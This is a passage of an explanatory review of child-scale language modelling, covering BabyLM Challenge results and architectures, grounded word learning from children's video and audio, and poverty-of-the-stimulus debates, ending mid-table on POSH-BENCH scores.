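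Scores on the tests also rose at different times. BLiMP accuracy climbed throughout training, while accuracy on the past tenses of invented words began to improve only after the first 10 to 50 million words. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been memorizing or overgeneralizing before they learned the pattern.

The 2026 round ended with a workshop at the EMNLP conference in Budapest in October. The scores below are from its public leaderboard, which is separate from the organisers' awards. According to Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, the leading Strict-Small model scored 42.25 overall on 8 September, and the best model from another team scored 41.80. The official GPT-2 baseline scored 37.38 (*Looped GPT-BERT*, 2026). These totals average seven language tests and two human-likeness tests, so they are not comparable with BLiMP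 percentages or the 2025 averages.

An AI system, Qiushi Engine, developed the leading model. It searched the literature, designed the methods and ran the experiments itself. The model's final training stage hid more of the words near each blank, so the model had to use information from further back in the passage.

The ten leading entries that Yang, Zhu and colleagues list scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP and 17% to 29% on Entity Tracking, the latter not far from chance. World knowledge was also weak, with both official Strict-Small baselines scoring about 50% on EWoK. With the larger budget, the best EWoK score was 59.54% when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared. That paper also found that the official GPT-2 baseline learned words in an order that correlated negatively with children's, so a network can reach a fair grammar score without learning the way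 a child does.

### How the strongest entries work

The 2023 and 2024 winners both build on LTG-BERT, a network designed for small corpora. Like its predecessor BERT, it learns by masked prediction, in which the training program hides some of the words in a passage and the network predicts each one from the words on both sides. If the hidden word is "who" in "Is the man who is tall happy?", a next-word model can use only "Is the man", which has many possible continuations. A masked model can also use "is tall happy", which makes "who" much more likely.

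Training a model to predict hidden words favours generalizations that link a word to what follows it as well as to what precedes it. It may also help when text is scarce, because the program can hide different words in the same sentence on each pass, whereas a next-word model makes the same predictions every time. The disadvantage is that the model gets feedback only on the hidden words.

LTG-BERT changes BERT in several ways:

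1. It hides runs of neighbouring words together. A network can often complete half of a familiar phrase from the other half. When the whole phrase is missing, it has to use the rest of the sentence.
2. It represents what a word is separately from how far away it is. What the network learns about two words in one part of a sentence then carries over more easily to another part, so it needs fewer examples.
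3. It rescales the numbers both before and after each layer's calculation, and uses a gate to control how much of a signal passes through. These changes have no obvious connection with grammar, but they can make training more stable and so affect which solution the optimizer reaches.

ELC-BERT, short for "Every Layer Counts BERT", won both text tracks in 2023 with one further change. Each layer of a transformer normally receives the sum of the previous layer's input and output. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a combination of the outputs of all earlier layers, in proportions learned during training. A later layer can then use simple information about a word directly, even if the layers in between don't preserve it. This is a soft preference, since the network can still learn to use mainly the most recent layer.

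GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, trains one set of weights on both masked and next-word prediction. BERT predicts a hidden word at that word's own position, while GPT-2 predicts a word one position earlier, at the last word it has read. To combine the two, GPT-BERT moves the masked predictions one position back. In the example above, it predicts "who" at the position of "man" in both modes, and only the words available to it differ. Next-word prediction gives it feedback on every word, and masked prediction trains it to use context from both sides. A generalization that serves both tasks is also less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

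The exact proportion of masked prediction in the mixture made little difference in the 2025 baselines. The organisers trained three versions, in which masked prediction made up 6.25%, 50% or 93.75% of training, and their best language averages in the Strict track were 62.0, 62.7 and 63.0. GPT-2, trained with no masked prediction, scored only 55.4, but it also had a different architecture and a peak learning rate 140 times lower. (The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step.) The comparison therefore shows that the whole recipe works better, but not how much of the gain comes from the mixture.

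The 2025 winners on the language tests changed how they choose which words to hide during training. AMLM, the Strict-Small winner, hides words less often if the model already predicts them easily, so the model spends more of its limited training passes on difficult words. The Strict winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore passages with varying amounts of text missing.

These designs get their scores from a bias that children probably do not share. A listener hears words in order and cannot use the rest of a sentence to predict a word before hearing it. Bazin and colleagues point out that a model trained only on masked prediction cannot generate sentences, and that surprisal from next-word models predicts people's reading times well. In the 2025 Strict track, the GPT-BERT version with the most next-word training had the best human-likeness score of the baselines, 26.5, while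 the version with the most masked training had the best language average.

### Unreliable methods and the role of compute

Many teams have tried a curriculum, in which a network starts with easy text and moves to harder text. They have ranked difficulty by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and depth of grammatical structure. None of these orderings has consistently improved the scores, although curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025. Choosing material based on the model's own errors has worked better. More child-directed speech has had mixed effects. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues describe, GPT-2 reached the same BLiMP score with 4.3 million words of CHILDES as with the same amount of Wikipedia.

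Some of the early progress came from more training on the same text. The 2024 organisers found that entries with more compute tended to score higher, which led to the cap. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues no longer found a strong relationship between compute and score in either text track. But the cap had reduced the differences in training length between entries, and there were only 15 models in Strict-Small and 7 in Strict, so this is weak evidence that compute no longer affected scores.

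GPT-BERT's scores suggest how much repeated passes over the training text might help. With 10 million words, the 2024 winner scored 81% on BLiMP, while the 2026 baseline, limited to ten passes, scored 72%. The two also differed in training text and settings, so the nine-point gap does not isolate the effect of repetition. Still, at least part of the apparent gain in data efficiency up to 2024 probably came from repetition that a child does not get.

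The baselines also show that a model's design matters when the number of words is fixed. In the 2026 Strict-Small track, GPT-BERT beat GPT-2 by six points on BLiMP with 31 million weights to GPT-2's 124 million. *Looped GPT-BERT* came within half a point of GPT-BERT with only 12 million weights. It runs the text through the same layers repeatedly, which uses more computation instead of more weights, as the cap permits. But its overall score of 35.42 was lower than GPT-2's.

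### What an average can hide

Each of BLiMP's 67 sets contributes about 1.5% of the total score. A model that got every pair right in 60 sets and every pair wrong in the other seven would score 89.6%, about the same as an individual human judge. Because a wrong rule produces consistent errors, a learner could get such a score despite having adopted the wrong grammar for a few constructions.

BLiMP also covers mostly core grammar, which is common in any large text, while the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate concerns rare constructions. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues built POSH-BENCH to test these. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 65% on it after training on 10 million words. On question formation, where the linear and hierarchical rules compete, GPT-2 barely exceeded chance even after 50 million.

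The 2023 round also measured inductive bias more directly with MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, which fine-tunes a model on examples that fit two rules at once. For instance, every sentence labeled "yes" might have "the" before "a" and a main verb ending in "-ing". The model then labels new sentences that fit only one of the rules, which shows whether it favors the surface rule about word order or the grammatical rule about the main verb. Most entries, including the Strict-Small winner, followed the surface rule, but the Strict winner leaned slightly towards the grammatical one. Both winners were versions of ELC-BERT, the first trained on 10 million words and the second on 100 million. The difference between them suggests that some of a network's bias towards syntax comes from the text it was trained on.

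Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute nor prove the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. This seems right. A network without language-specific biases that learned the disputed rules from realistic input would show that such biases are unnecessary. The failure of a few dozen designs to do this shows only that those designs are inadequate. But their success on core grammar shows that a learner can acquire agreement and much else from 10 million words without built-in rules of grammar.

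### Beyond English

A bias that works well for English might suit only languages like English, which rely heavily on word order. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers check this by providing child-scale corpora, tests and baseline models for 45 languages. The target for each language is text equivalent to 100 million English words, but many languages have much less. Bazin and colleagues describe three tiers of 100 million, 10 million and 1 million words.

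Word counts are a poor way to compare amounts of text across languages, since one language may use a single word where another uses several. The 2026 multilingual track therefore adjusts the counts by how much storage the same content requires in each language. 100 megabytes of English correspond to about 105 of Dutch and 99 of Chinese. Entrants can divide 100 million words among the three languages as they choose.

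*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best scores on minimal pairs as of 6 May 2026 were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. The English model was trained on about 100 million words and the other two on 50 million. The similar scores suggest that small networks can learn a good deal of grammar in all three languages. They do not show that the languages are equally easy to learn, because each language's test uses different constructions and sentences. The kind of training text also varies. Some BabyBabelLM collections contain almost no transcribed speech, while many of the smallest consist almost entirely of it, and this could explain a difference in scores between two languages.

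The advantage of masked models may also be smaller outside English. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate competition with 18 teams in its final stage. A masked model won the language-understanding track with 60.99 points, while a GPT-2 entry scored 60.75.

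## Do sight, sound and conversation explain the gap?

Children might need fewer words than networks because their input is richer, even if their inductive biases are no better. Suppose an adult asks "Is that the kitty?" while a child is looking at a cat. The adult's voice rises at the end, and if the child answers, the adult responds. A transcript contains only the four words. If the child can learn from the rest of the scene much of what a network has to work out from text, the data gap makes the two look more different as learners than they are.

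Researchers test this explanation by changing a network's input while keeping its design the same. If a generic network learns more from the same number of words when it also receives pictures, then pictures can partly substitute for an inductive bias. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the pictures may contain nothing useful for the task, or the network may lack the biases it needs to use them.

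### Child-directed speech and easy-to-hard ordering

Adults talk to children in fragments and questions, with fewer complete statements than in other kinds of language. This simplicity might make child-directed speech good training text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. In the most favourable result, Huebner and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 5 million weights on 5 million words of child-directed speech. On Zorro, a set of minimal pairs with a small vocabulary, it matched a standard network with 125 million weights trained on 30 billion words.

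That result shows that 5 million words of child-directed speech are enough to do well on Zorro, but not that other text would have been worse. In 2024, Feng and colleagues compared networks trained on child-directed speech with similar networks trained on Wikipedia, artificial dialogues and the BabyLM mixture. Child-directed speech led to slightly lower scores on Zorro and much lower scores on judging which words have similar meanings. A study led by Padovani found that child-directed speech also led to worse results than Wikipedia on many minimal-pair tests in English, French and German.

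Ordering text from easy to hard has not reliably helped BabyLM entrants, but it has clearly worked once with child-directed speech. Salhan and colleagues (2024) used orderings based on child development in five languages, and their networks beat Wikipedia-trained ones on minimal pairs by more than 10%. Padovani and colleagues conclude that child-directed speech helps only on very specific tests or with particular training methods. Because most networks gain no such advantage from child-directed speech, its simplicity is unlikely to explain much of children's advantage.

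### What one family's talk can teach

A corpus such as CHILDES combines the speech of many households, whereas a child learns mostly from one. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained networks on the speech of single families. They used transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos from head-mounted cameras that young children wear at home. The transcripts cover 20 English-speaking families and contain 2.8 million tokens, less than an average child hears in six months. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a GPT-2 network with 124 million weights, averaged over five random seeds. Chance accuracy is 50%.

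| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (Zorro) | Inherited properties (COMPS) | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| The largest family | 726,000 | 58.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| 20 families, cut to about that size | 734,000 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| 20 families, all text | 2,842,000 | 67.1 | 50.5 | 50.1 |

COMPS tests whether a model infers that a made-up kind of animal or object has the properties of its larger category. Grammar scores improved steadily with more text, but COMPS scores barely changed and world knowledge stayed at chance. GPT-BERT reached almost the same grammar score, 67.0%.

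We would expect this difference between grammar and world knowledge if children learn about the world mainly by means other than language. Adults seldom tell a toddler that a dropped cup will fall, because both can see it. But the same network might learn such facts from more text. Feng and colleagues found that scores for word meaning and world knowledge rose faster with artificial dialogues, which a large language model had written to cover many situations.

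They also looked for features of a family's speech that predict how well a model trained on it performs. Besides the amount of speech, the best predictors were a combination of word statistics and features of the interaction between child and caregiver. They tested 175 features on only 25 training sets, several of which shared text, so some features would probably have correlated with the scores by chance. The result is best treated as a hypothesis to test on larger collections.

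In October 2026, a follow-up by Feng and Frank, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, used an enlarged version of BabyView to study what a network learns from a particular home. They trained 144 small networks, nine for each of 16 children, on 100,000 words each, and tested every network on new speech from every home. Surprisal was 0.77 bits per word lower for speech from a network's own home than for speech from the others, so the network gave the actual words there about 1.7 times the probability on average. The advantage was still about 0.46 bits per word in recordings made 6 to 12 months later.

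Most of this advantage came from vocabulary. About 95% of it came from the 6% of test words missing from the training text. These words can include names, household terms and transcription errors. A 5-gram model, which sees only the four preceding words, produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes, with a correlation of 0.91. Differences between children on Zorro were small compared with differences between repeated runs.

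Feng and Frank also kept the total at 100,000 words while drawing them from more children. Going from one child to 18 reduced surprisal on speech from all the homes by about 0.36 bits per word, but grammar scores showed no clear trend. This fits the observation that children from very different homes learn much the same grammar. The evidence is weak, though, because an average child hears 100,000 words in about five days, and networks trained on so little text learn hardly any grammar, which leaves little that could differ between them.

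### Learning words from a child's view

Sight should help most with the names of things. If a child often sees a ball when she hears "ball", she can connect the two even if she is unsure what the speaker means on any one occasion. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months.

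Their model has two parts. One converts a video frame into a list of numbers v, and the other converts an utterance into a list u of the same length. Training compares each frame with the utterance that accompanied it and with other utterances from the recordings. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the penalty for frame i as

−log [exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ)].

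The product vᵢ·uⱼ is large when frame i and utterance j match well, and the constant τ sets how much differences in match matter. If the model scores four utterances equally, the correct one gets a share of 1/4 and the penalty is 1.39 nats. If training raises vᵢ·uᵢ/τ to 3 while the values for the other three stay at 0, the share rises to 87% and the penalty falls to 0.14. A second penalty works the same way with frames and utterances swapped. Because "ball" occurs with balls much more often than with other objects, lowering the penalties over many frames brings the vectors for the word and the object closer together.

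To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four frames from the child's video. It chose the right frame 62% of the time, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, compared with 25% for guessing. It did less well on pictures from outside the child's experience. Still, a fairly generic network had learned the meanings of common nouns from a small part of one child's life, without the built-in assumption, found in some theories of word learning, that words name objects.

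However, the model could not have learned grammar. It represented an utterance as the average of its words, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" had the same representation. It therefore could not express either the linear or the hierarchical rule for questions.

A single child's recordings might also have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children, including the first, and trained separate models for each child. Automatic transcription gave them 266,000 utterances, about seven times as many as before. The models learned to match words with objects for all three children. Replacing the average with a small transformer, which is sensitive to word order, changed the scores only modestly, and the choice of design mattered less than which child's recordings the model was trained on.

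### A data gap in vision

In October 2026, Frank, Tan and colleagues extended the method to 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children (*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*). They also varied the training of the vision part, using only BabyView frames for one version and about 1.7 billion selected images from the internet for another. Each model then had to pick the picture that matched a word, again from four choices, for 60 common objects.

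The largest model scored 81.6% with internet-trained vision. Scores with vision trained on the children's own video were above chance but far lower at every amount of data. Unfamiliarity with the style of the test pictures does not explain the difference, because the internet-trained version also scored higher on frames from BabyView.

So sight can supply the meanings of nouns, but only to a learner that already sees well. At one image per second, a child with 4,000 waking hours a year would need about 118 years to look at 1.7 billion images, so there is a data gap in vision too. Frank and colleagues leave open whether children get good visual representations from experience or partly from evolution. If evolution supplies them, they would be an innate bias that helps with language but isn't specific to it.

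Most of what children hear doesn't describe what they see. Only 10% of the utterances referred to something visible in the frame according to an automatic rating, though a comparison with human ratings suggested the true figure was about 16%. A model trained on just the utterances that passed the automatic rating scored 88.8%, higher than the model trained on everything. Removing those utterances from the full corpus sharply reduced accuracy. So a child who could tell from gaze or pointing when a word names something in view would have an advantage over a model that treats every utterance alike.

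The models also improved along a different curve from children. Children recognize few of the test words at one year old but learn them rapidly during the second year, as their vocabulary growth accelerates. Giving the models visual input did not reproduce this acceleration.

### Language without sight

Children born blind grow up to be fluent, which suggests that sight doesn't explain most of the gap. Their vocabularies do grow more slowly at first. Campbell, Righter and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing language input in the homes of blind and sighted children*, report an average delay of about 7.5 months, with only around 20% of blind children scoring above the 50th percentile for vocabulary. But blind children's grammar seems to keep pace with their vocabulary, since blind and sighted children who know the same number of words have similar grammatical skills.

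The delay also varies a good deal. Campbell, Righter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children* that some blind children have vocabulary and grammar appropriate for their age from the earliest stages. The review *Language and communication development in preschool children with visual impairment* cites brain-imaging research in which visually impaired children acquired language in the same pattern as sighted children, but more slowly.

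By a rough calculation, sight can account for very little of the gap. A child hears about 4 million words in 7.5 months at the average rate. If blind children hear as much speech as others and need only an extra 7.5 months of it to catch up, sight reduces the number of words a child needs by a few million, while the data gap is trillions of words.

One reason may be that language contains much of the information that sight would supply. Frank and colleagues trained a simple text model on the same BabyView utterances, using only information about which words occur near each other. Its scores for how closely nouns are related correlated at 0.45 with adults' judgments, compared with 0.31 for the best model that learned from pictures. A blind child can use these patterns too. She can also touch objects, follow sounds and talk with her parents. Her success shows that vision is unnecessary, but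 she may still need some other contact with the world.

### Learning from sound

Speech contains information that a transcript loses, such as pitch, pauses and emphasis, which can signal where phrases begin and end. But speech is also much harder to learn from. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, explains that the same word sounds different each time, depending on the speaker, the speed and the neighbouring sounds, and that no universal cue marks where one word stops and the next starts. Written text separates words with spaces and usually spells each one the same way, so in this respect a language model has an easier task than an infant.

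A Princeton group led by Uri Hasson has made the most ambitious attempt so far to model learning from sound. Its First 1,000 Days project recorded 15 families for 12 to 14 hours a day from a child's birth. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network for each of eight of these children, using 6 million to 27 million transcribed words per child. They posted the work as a preprint in March 2026. *Science* has since published it, according to a Russian news report, Кузнецова–Фантони's *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (2026).

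Each network starts with random weights and no list of sounds or words. It learns in two stages that overlap in time:

1. An encoder cuts the speech into slices of 20 milliseconds and sorts them into 512 categories that it finds for itself.
2. A decoder learns to predict the next category from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.

The network went through the recordings in their original order, one day at a time. At the end of each day, it replayed speech sampled from earlier days, with recent days sampled more often. Every week, Raviv and colleagues tested it on the following week's speech. They counted a word as learned once the decoder had confidently predicted the sounds through at least 90% of the word on 15 occasions.

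The network for one child, called Coral in the paper, had categories for 38 of the 39 English speech sounds after about 15 months of simulated time. By 24 months it had learned nearly all of the 649 checklist words, at about the same pace as Coral. Across the eight children, the networks' timing on each vocabulary milestone differed from the child's by an average of 22 days.

That close match is less impressive than it looks, because Raviv and colleagues used each child's vocabulary to set up her network. They set the rate of weight updates by the age at which she understood 50 words, timed the decoder's learning by the age at which she knew half the checklist, and chose the amount of replay that best fitted her progress. These choices considerably helped the networks reach those points at the right ages. The steepness of the children's learning curves was a harder test, and the networks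 matched it only partly, starting late and then learning somewhat too fast.

### Why replay and dense input mattered

The network did not learn words effectively when it was trained on each day's speech only once, and it still struggled with up to five exposures. Its performance levelled off at about 25 to 30. Raviv and colleagues compare replay to the way sleep consolidates memories. Replay may also help because the network learns gradually. Each update changes its weights only slightly, so one encounter with a word has little effect, and later updates can erase that effect unless the word is repeated soon enough.

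Replay also increases the total number of updates. The training schedule called for about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words. Without replay, a network with 25 exposures would have made only about 4,000 at the same hourly rate. The experiment shows that this network needs a great deal of repetition, but it doesn't separate the benefit of remembering old speech from the benefit of more training.

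It is uncertain whether children's brains do anything comparable. From the age of 14 months, the network receives 8 hours of speech a day, so 24 replays amount to 192 hours. A child would have to replay speech at 16 times normal speed to fit that into 12 hours of sleep. If children do replay much of what they hear, then counting each utterance once understates how much language they process. Coral's network received about 10 million words a year but processed each one 25 times, for a total of 250 million.

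The amount of daily speech mattered just as much. With 10% of Coral's recordings, her network learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With 30% it learned 80 of them, and with 70% it learned roughly 90% of what it learned from the full set. Rare words were affected more. When Raviv and colleagues counted every word in the household, not just those on the checklist, half the recordings yielded only 19% of the full vocabulary. Most words in any language are uncommon, and halving the speech halves the network's chances to learn each one, which may leave too few chances for many of them.

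Children cope with sparse input far better than Coral's network does. The least talkative homes in Frank's estimates provide about 100,000 words a month, or 12% of Coral's rate, and children there still learn to talk. The network might do better with settings chosen for small amounts of data. But the result suggests that a child learns more from each hearing than the network does, and richer input was supposed to explain that advantage.

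The network's input also lacked most of the richness of real speech. Raviv and colleagues had a computer voice read the transcripts aloud to remove background noise, but this removed the speakers' natural intonation too. The experiment shows that a general learner can find speech sounds and words in clean audio, but it did not test whether intonation makes grammar easier to learn.

Learning words in this sense requires very little grammar. The network counts as knowing "happy" if it can predict the rest of the word from its beginning, even if it hasn't learned what the word means. It could recognize every word in "Is the man who is tall happy?" and still rate the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?" as equally likely. Raviv and colleagues leave syntax for future work.

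### Feedback and conversation

Children also take part in conversations, and adults respond to what they say. The BabyLM Challenge's teacher track was one attempt to imitate this, but none of its entries beat the text-only models. Padovani and colleagues describe several other attempts. In one, Ma and colleagues judged a learner network's continuations against a teacher network's, and the learner then did better than ordinary networks at predicting words in test sentences. In another, Stöpler and colleagues had one network summarize a passage so that a second could answer a question about it. Rewarding the first network changed how it wrote but did not improve its scores on language tests.

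Parents often ask a child to clarify an unclear remark, and the child may then produce a more grammatical version. Nikolaus and Fourtassi came closest to reproducing this by training a network to avoid utterances likely to prompt such a request. The network produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but the training had mixed or no effects on its BLiMP and Zorro scores.

Padovani and colleagues tried both dialogue and reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network to earn higher rewards. They first trained a network on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, in groups of three consecutive turns. It scored 64.3% on a test of choosing a child's real reply over a random one of the same length, compared with 58.1% for a baseline network. But on BLiMP it scored 56.1%, compared with the baseline's 72.2%.

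Padovani and colleagues then fine-tuned the network in two ways. The first trained it on pairs of real and random replies to raise the probability of the real ones, which improved its score on the reply test to 68.4%. In the second, the network generated replies to recorded remarks by caregivers, and a larger language model helped to score them. They tried four kinds of reward, including similarity to the larger model's reply and a direct rating of quality, and all four lowered the score on the reply test. BLiMP scores stayed between 55% and 57% with every method.

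The training signals may explain why grammar did not improve. In the first method, both replies came from real children, so grammar was rarely a reason to prefer one over the other. One of the four rewards counted only how many words a reply shared with the larger model's, so scrambling the reply's words would not have changed its score. These results are evidence against particular forms of feedback, but they don't show that conversation fails to help children.

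*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling* adds a small piece of evidence about the child's part in conversation. When Feng and Frank removed the child's speech from the training text, surprisal on new speech rose by 0.26 bits per word more than when they removed the same amount of text at random. Grammar scores hardly changed. But the training text only included transcripts of what the child said, and reading those is very different from deciding what to say.

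A child can point at an unfamiliar animal and ask what it is, or rephrase a request that nobody understood, so she gets the examples she needs when she needs them. The networks in these experiments could not do this, because the caregivers' remarks came from recordings and could not depend on what the network had just said. Letting a network choose its questions would test this part of the rival explanation more fairly. It would still not completely separate input from bias, since a learner needs some preference about what to ask.

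## Can networks learn rules that a child's input barely shows?

Networks trained on as many words as a child hears do well on common grammar. To compare them with children on rules that only rare sentences distinguish from the alternatives, we need to know how early children follow those rules and how much of this evidence they have heard by then.

### What children say and what they hear

Crain and Nakayama published the best-known test of the question rule in 1987. An experimenter asked young children to put questions to a puppet, with instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The children had to form questions with an auxiliary inside the subject. Yang and colleagues report that children between 3 years 2 months and 4 years 7 months got 38% right, and older children, up to 5 years 11 months, got 80% right.

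The younger children's score of 38% doesn't mean that they preferred the linear rule, because they had to produce a question rather than choose between two and could go wrong in many ways. A common error was an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" None of the children made the error that the linear rule predicts, which is to leave out the auxiliary inside the subject. But we can't tell which auxiliary the child copied to the front in the example, because both are "is". Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, cite a later study by Ambridge and colleagues in which children occasionally made errors that fit the linear rule. Children's preference for the hierarchical rule is therefore strong but not perfect.

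Pullum and Scholz found separating questions in newspapers and literature. Legate and Yang replied in the same year, 2002, that such questions make up less than 0.1% of child-directed speech. Yang and colleagues found a rate of 0.22% in a 100-million-word corpus, but that corpus includes books and film subtitles. They also chose to overcount rather than undercount, by including any question whose subject contains a relative clause, such as "How could anyone that was awake not hear that?"

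Even if sentences that distinguish between two rules are rare, a child may hear thousands of them. Sentences in the CHILDES archive average five words, so a child who has heard 34 million words by age five has heard about 7 million sentences. If 0.1% of those distinguished between the rules, the child would have heard 7,000 examples. An ideal Bayesian learner choosing between only two rules needs just a few. But Lan, Chemla and Katzir point out in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* that a real learner might dismiss such rare sentences as noise, or might use other evidence that nobody thought to count. Counting alone therefore can't settle whether the input is sufficient.

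Perfors and colleagues' Bayesian learner avoided this problem because it scored whole grammars against a corpus. However, the corpus contained only each word's part of speech, such as noun or auxiliary, which a child has to work out for herself. Neural networks can learn from the words themselves and from much larger corpora.

### What success and failure can prove

In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) explain how to use networks to test claims that children need a certain advantage, such as an innate bias or direct examples of a construction, to learn a piece of grammar. Researchers train a network without that advantage and test whether it learns the grammar anyway. For example, they could remove every sentence with three nested clauses from the training data, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where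 the girl lives," and then test whether the network prefers "lives" to "live" in new sentences of this kind.

If the network succeeds and has no other important advantage over a child, the grammar is learnable without the disputed help. If it fails, the cause might be the missing help, but it might also be the lack of sight, conversation or intonation. To rule these out, researchers would have to give the network everything else a child has, which is much harder than reducing its training text. Success is therefore more informative than failure, so the method can support empiricist claims better than nativist ones.

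A network that learns a rule without a particular bias shows that the bias is unnecessary, but children might still have it. Being born with useful knowledge gives a child a head start, so evolution could build in something that experience would also have taught. The comparison also requires that the network have no unfair advantages, such as edited writing, punctuation, a very large working memory or far more text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates the claim that grammar is unlearnable from text even in principle from the weaker claim that a child's actual input is too thin. The success of large chatbots counts against the first claim, but only networks trained on realistic input can test the second.

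Bowers argues in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* that the training conditions and resources of networks and children remain poorly matched. This is a fair warning about any direct comparison, but researchers can decide every sentence a network reads, which they can't do with children. For people, they can do this only with invented languages, which often have fewer than 50 words, as *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) observes.

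Lan and colleagues argue that a network's failures can still be informative. Engineers have spent decades adjusting networks to predict language well, so any hidden biases probably help with grammar more than they hinder it. A failure is therefore somewhat harder to blame on the network. But engineers have mostly selected for good prediction of common sentences, so their adjustments may do little for rare constructions.

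### Are networks blank slates?

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. He reasoned that the models succeed even though their architecture is "relatively unconstrained", and he predicted that training on very small datasets would inevitably improve. Kodner, Payne and Heinz dispute both points in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023).

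They first argue that networks have strong biases that nobody understands well. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several network designs on the same small dataset, which fitted both a hierarchical and a linear function. Some designs inferred the hierarchical function and others the linear one. Because the data fitted both, these preferences reflect the designs' own biases.

Their second argument, from the mathematics of learning, is that no procedure can learn every computable language from every possible kind of data with a feasible amount of time and examples. Piantadosi had cited a 2007 proof by Chater and Vitányi that an ideal learner can acquire any computable language from grammatical examples alone. Kodner and colleagues reply that the proof restricts how the examples are generated and allows the learner calculations that no computer can complete. A practical learner therefore needs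 a restricted set of hypotheses, which Kodner and colleagues take as clear support for the poverty of the stimulus.

The mathematics shows that learners need constraints, but not that the constraints must be specific to language. Piantadosi himself suggested building "architectural biases" into networks to help them learn from less text, and Kodner and colleagues ask what these would be if not a form of universal grammar. If every bias that helps with language counts as universal grammar, a transformer already has universal grammar and there is little left to dispute. The disagreement matters only if the term means something specific to language, as it does for Chomsky.

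Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, more usefully compares the child's initial learning capacity to an untrained architecture, since a trained model resembles an adult who already knows a language. In Chesi's view, the success of some models does not refute Chomsky's programme, but an architecture can express a theory of what the learner starts with. Training that architecture on a child's input would then test the theory.

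Kodner and colleagues expected little progress with small datasets because the field rewarded ever larger models. The BabyLM entries have since shown that 10 million words are enough for most core grammar. Their objection that networks can pass minimal-pair tests by using statistical shortcuts has held up better. Yang and colleagues also tested 5-gram models on POSH-BENCH, so readers can check its results for such shortcuts.

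### Four rules on a child's budget

POSH-BENCH covers four areas of grammar with nine kinds of minimal pair:

- In question formation, "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not. Other pairs have subjects such as "the man who the boy did see" and "the man the boy did see".
- Islands are phrases that a question word cannot move out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not. Likewise, English allows "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" but not "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" A third kind of pair contrasts "What did the girl see that he likes?" with the ungrammatical "What did the girl see whether he likes?"
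- Binding determines what a word like "herself" refers to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, but "himself" would be wrong there. Harder pairs add another noun, as in "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where "herself" would be wrong.
- English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "When do you wanna laugh?" They cannot do so in "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing.

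Yang and colleagues trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller child-oriented corpora is transcribed speech. They made one version without direct evidence and another of equal length with direct evidence at its natural rate. A third set of corpora came from Wikipedia. They did not make a filtered version at 100 million words, which they judged too much input for early childhood. The table gives transformers' accuracy in per cent (chance is 50%), with a 5-gram model and the original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, for comparison.

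| Training text | Questions | Islands | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 55.7 | 68.2 | 52.8 | 77.7 |
| 10 million, direct evidence kept | 55.0 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 64.9 |
| 10 million, Wikipedia | 61.0 | 68.0 | 45.7 | 25.6 |
| 30 million, removed | 54.7 | 72.0 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| 30 million, kept | 53.3 | 78.9 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| 30 million, Wikipedia | 59.2 | 76.1 | 63.1 | 52.4 |
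| 50 million, removed | 53.8 | 72.2 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| 50 million, kept | 54.1 | 76.2 | 62.1 | 75.2 |
| 50 million, Wikipedia | 58.7 | 75.7 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| 100 million, kept | 51.9 | 81.5 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
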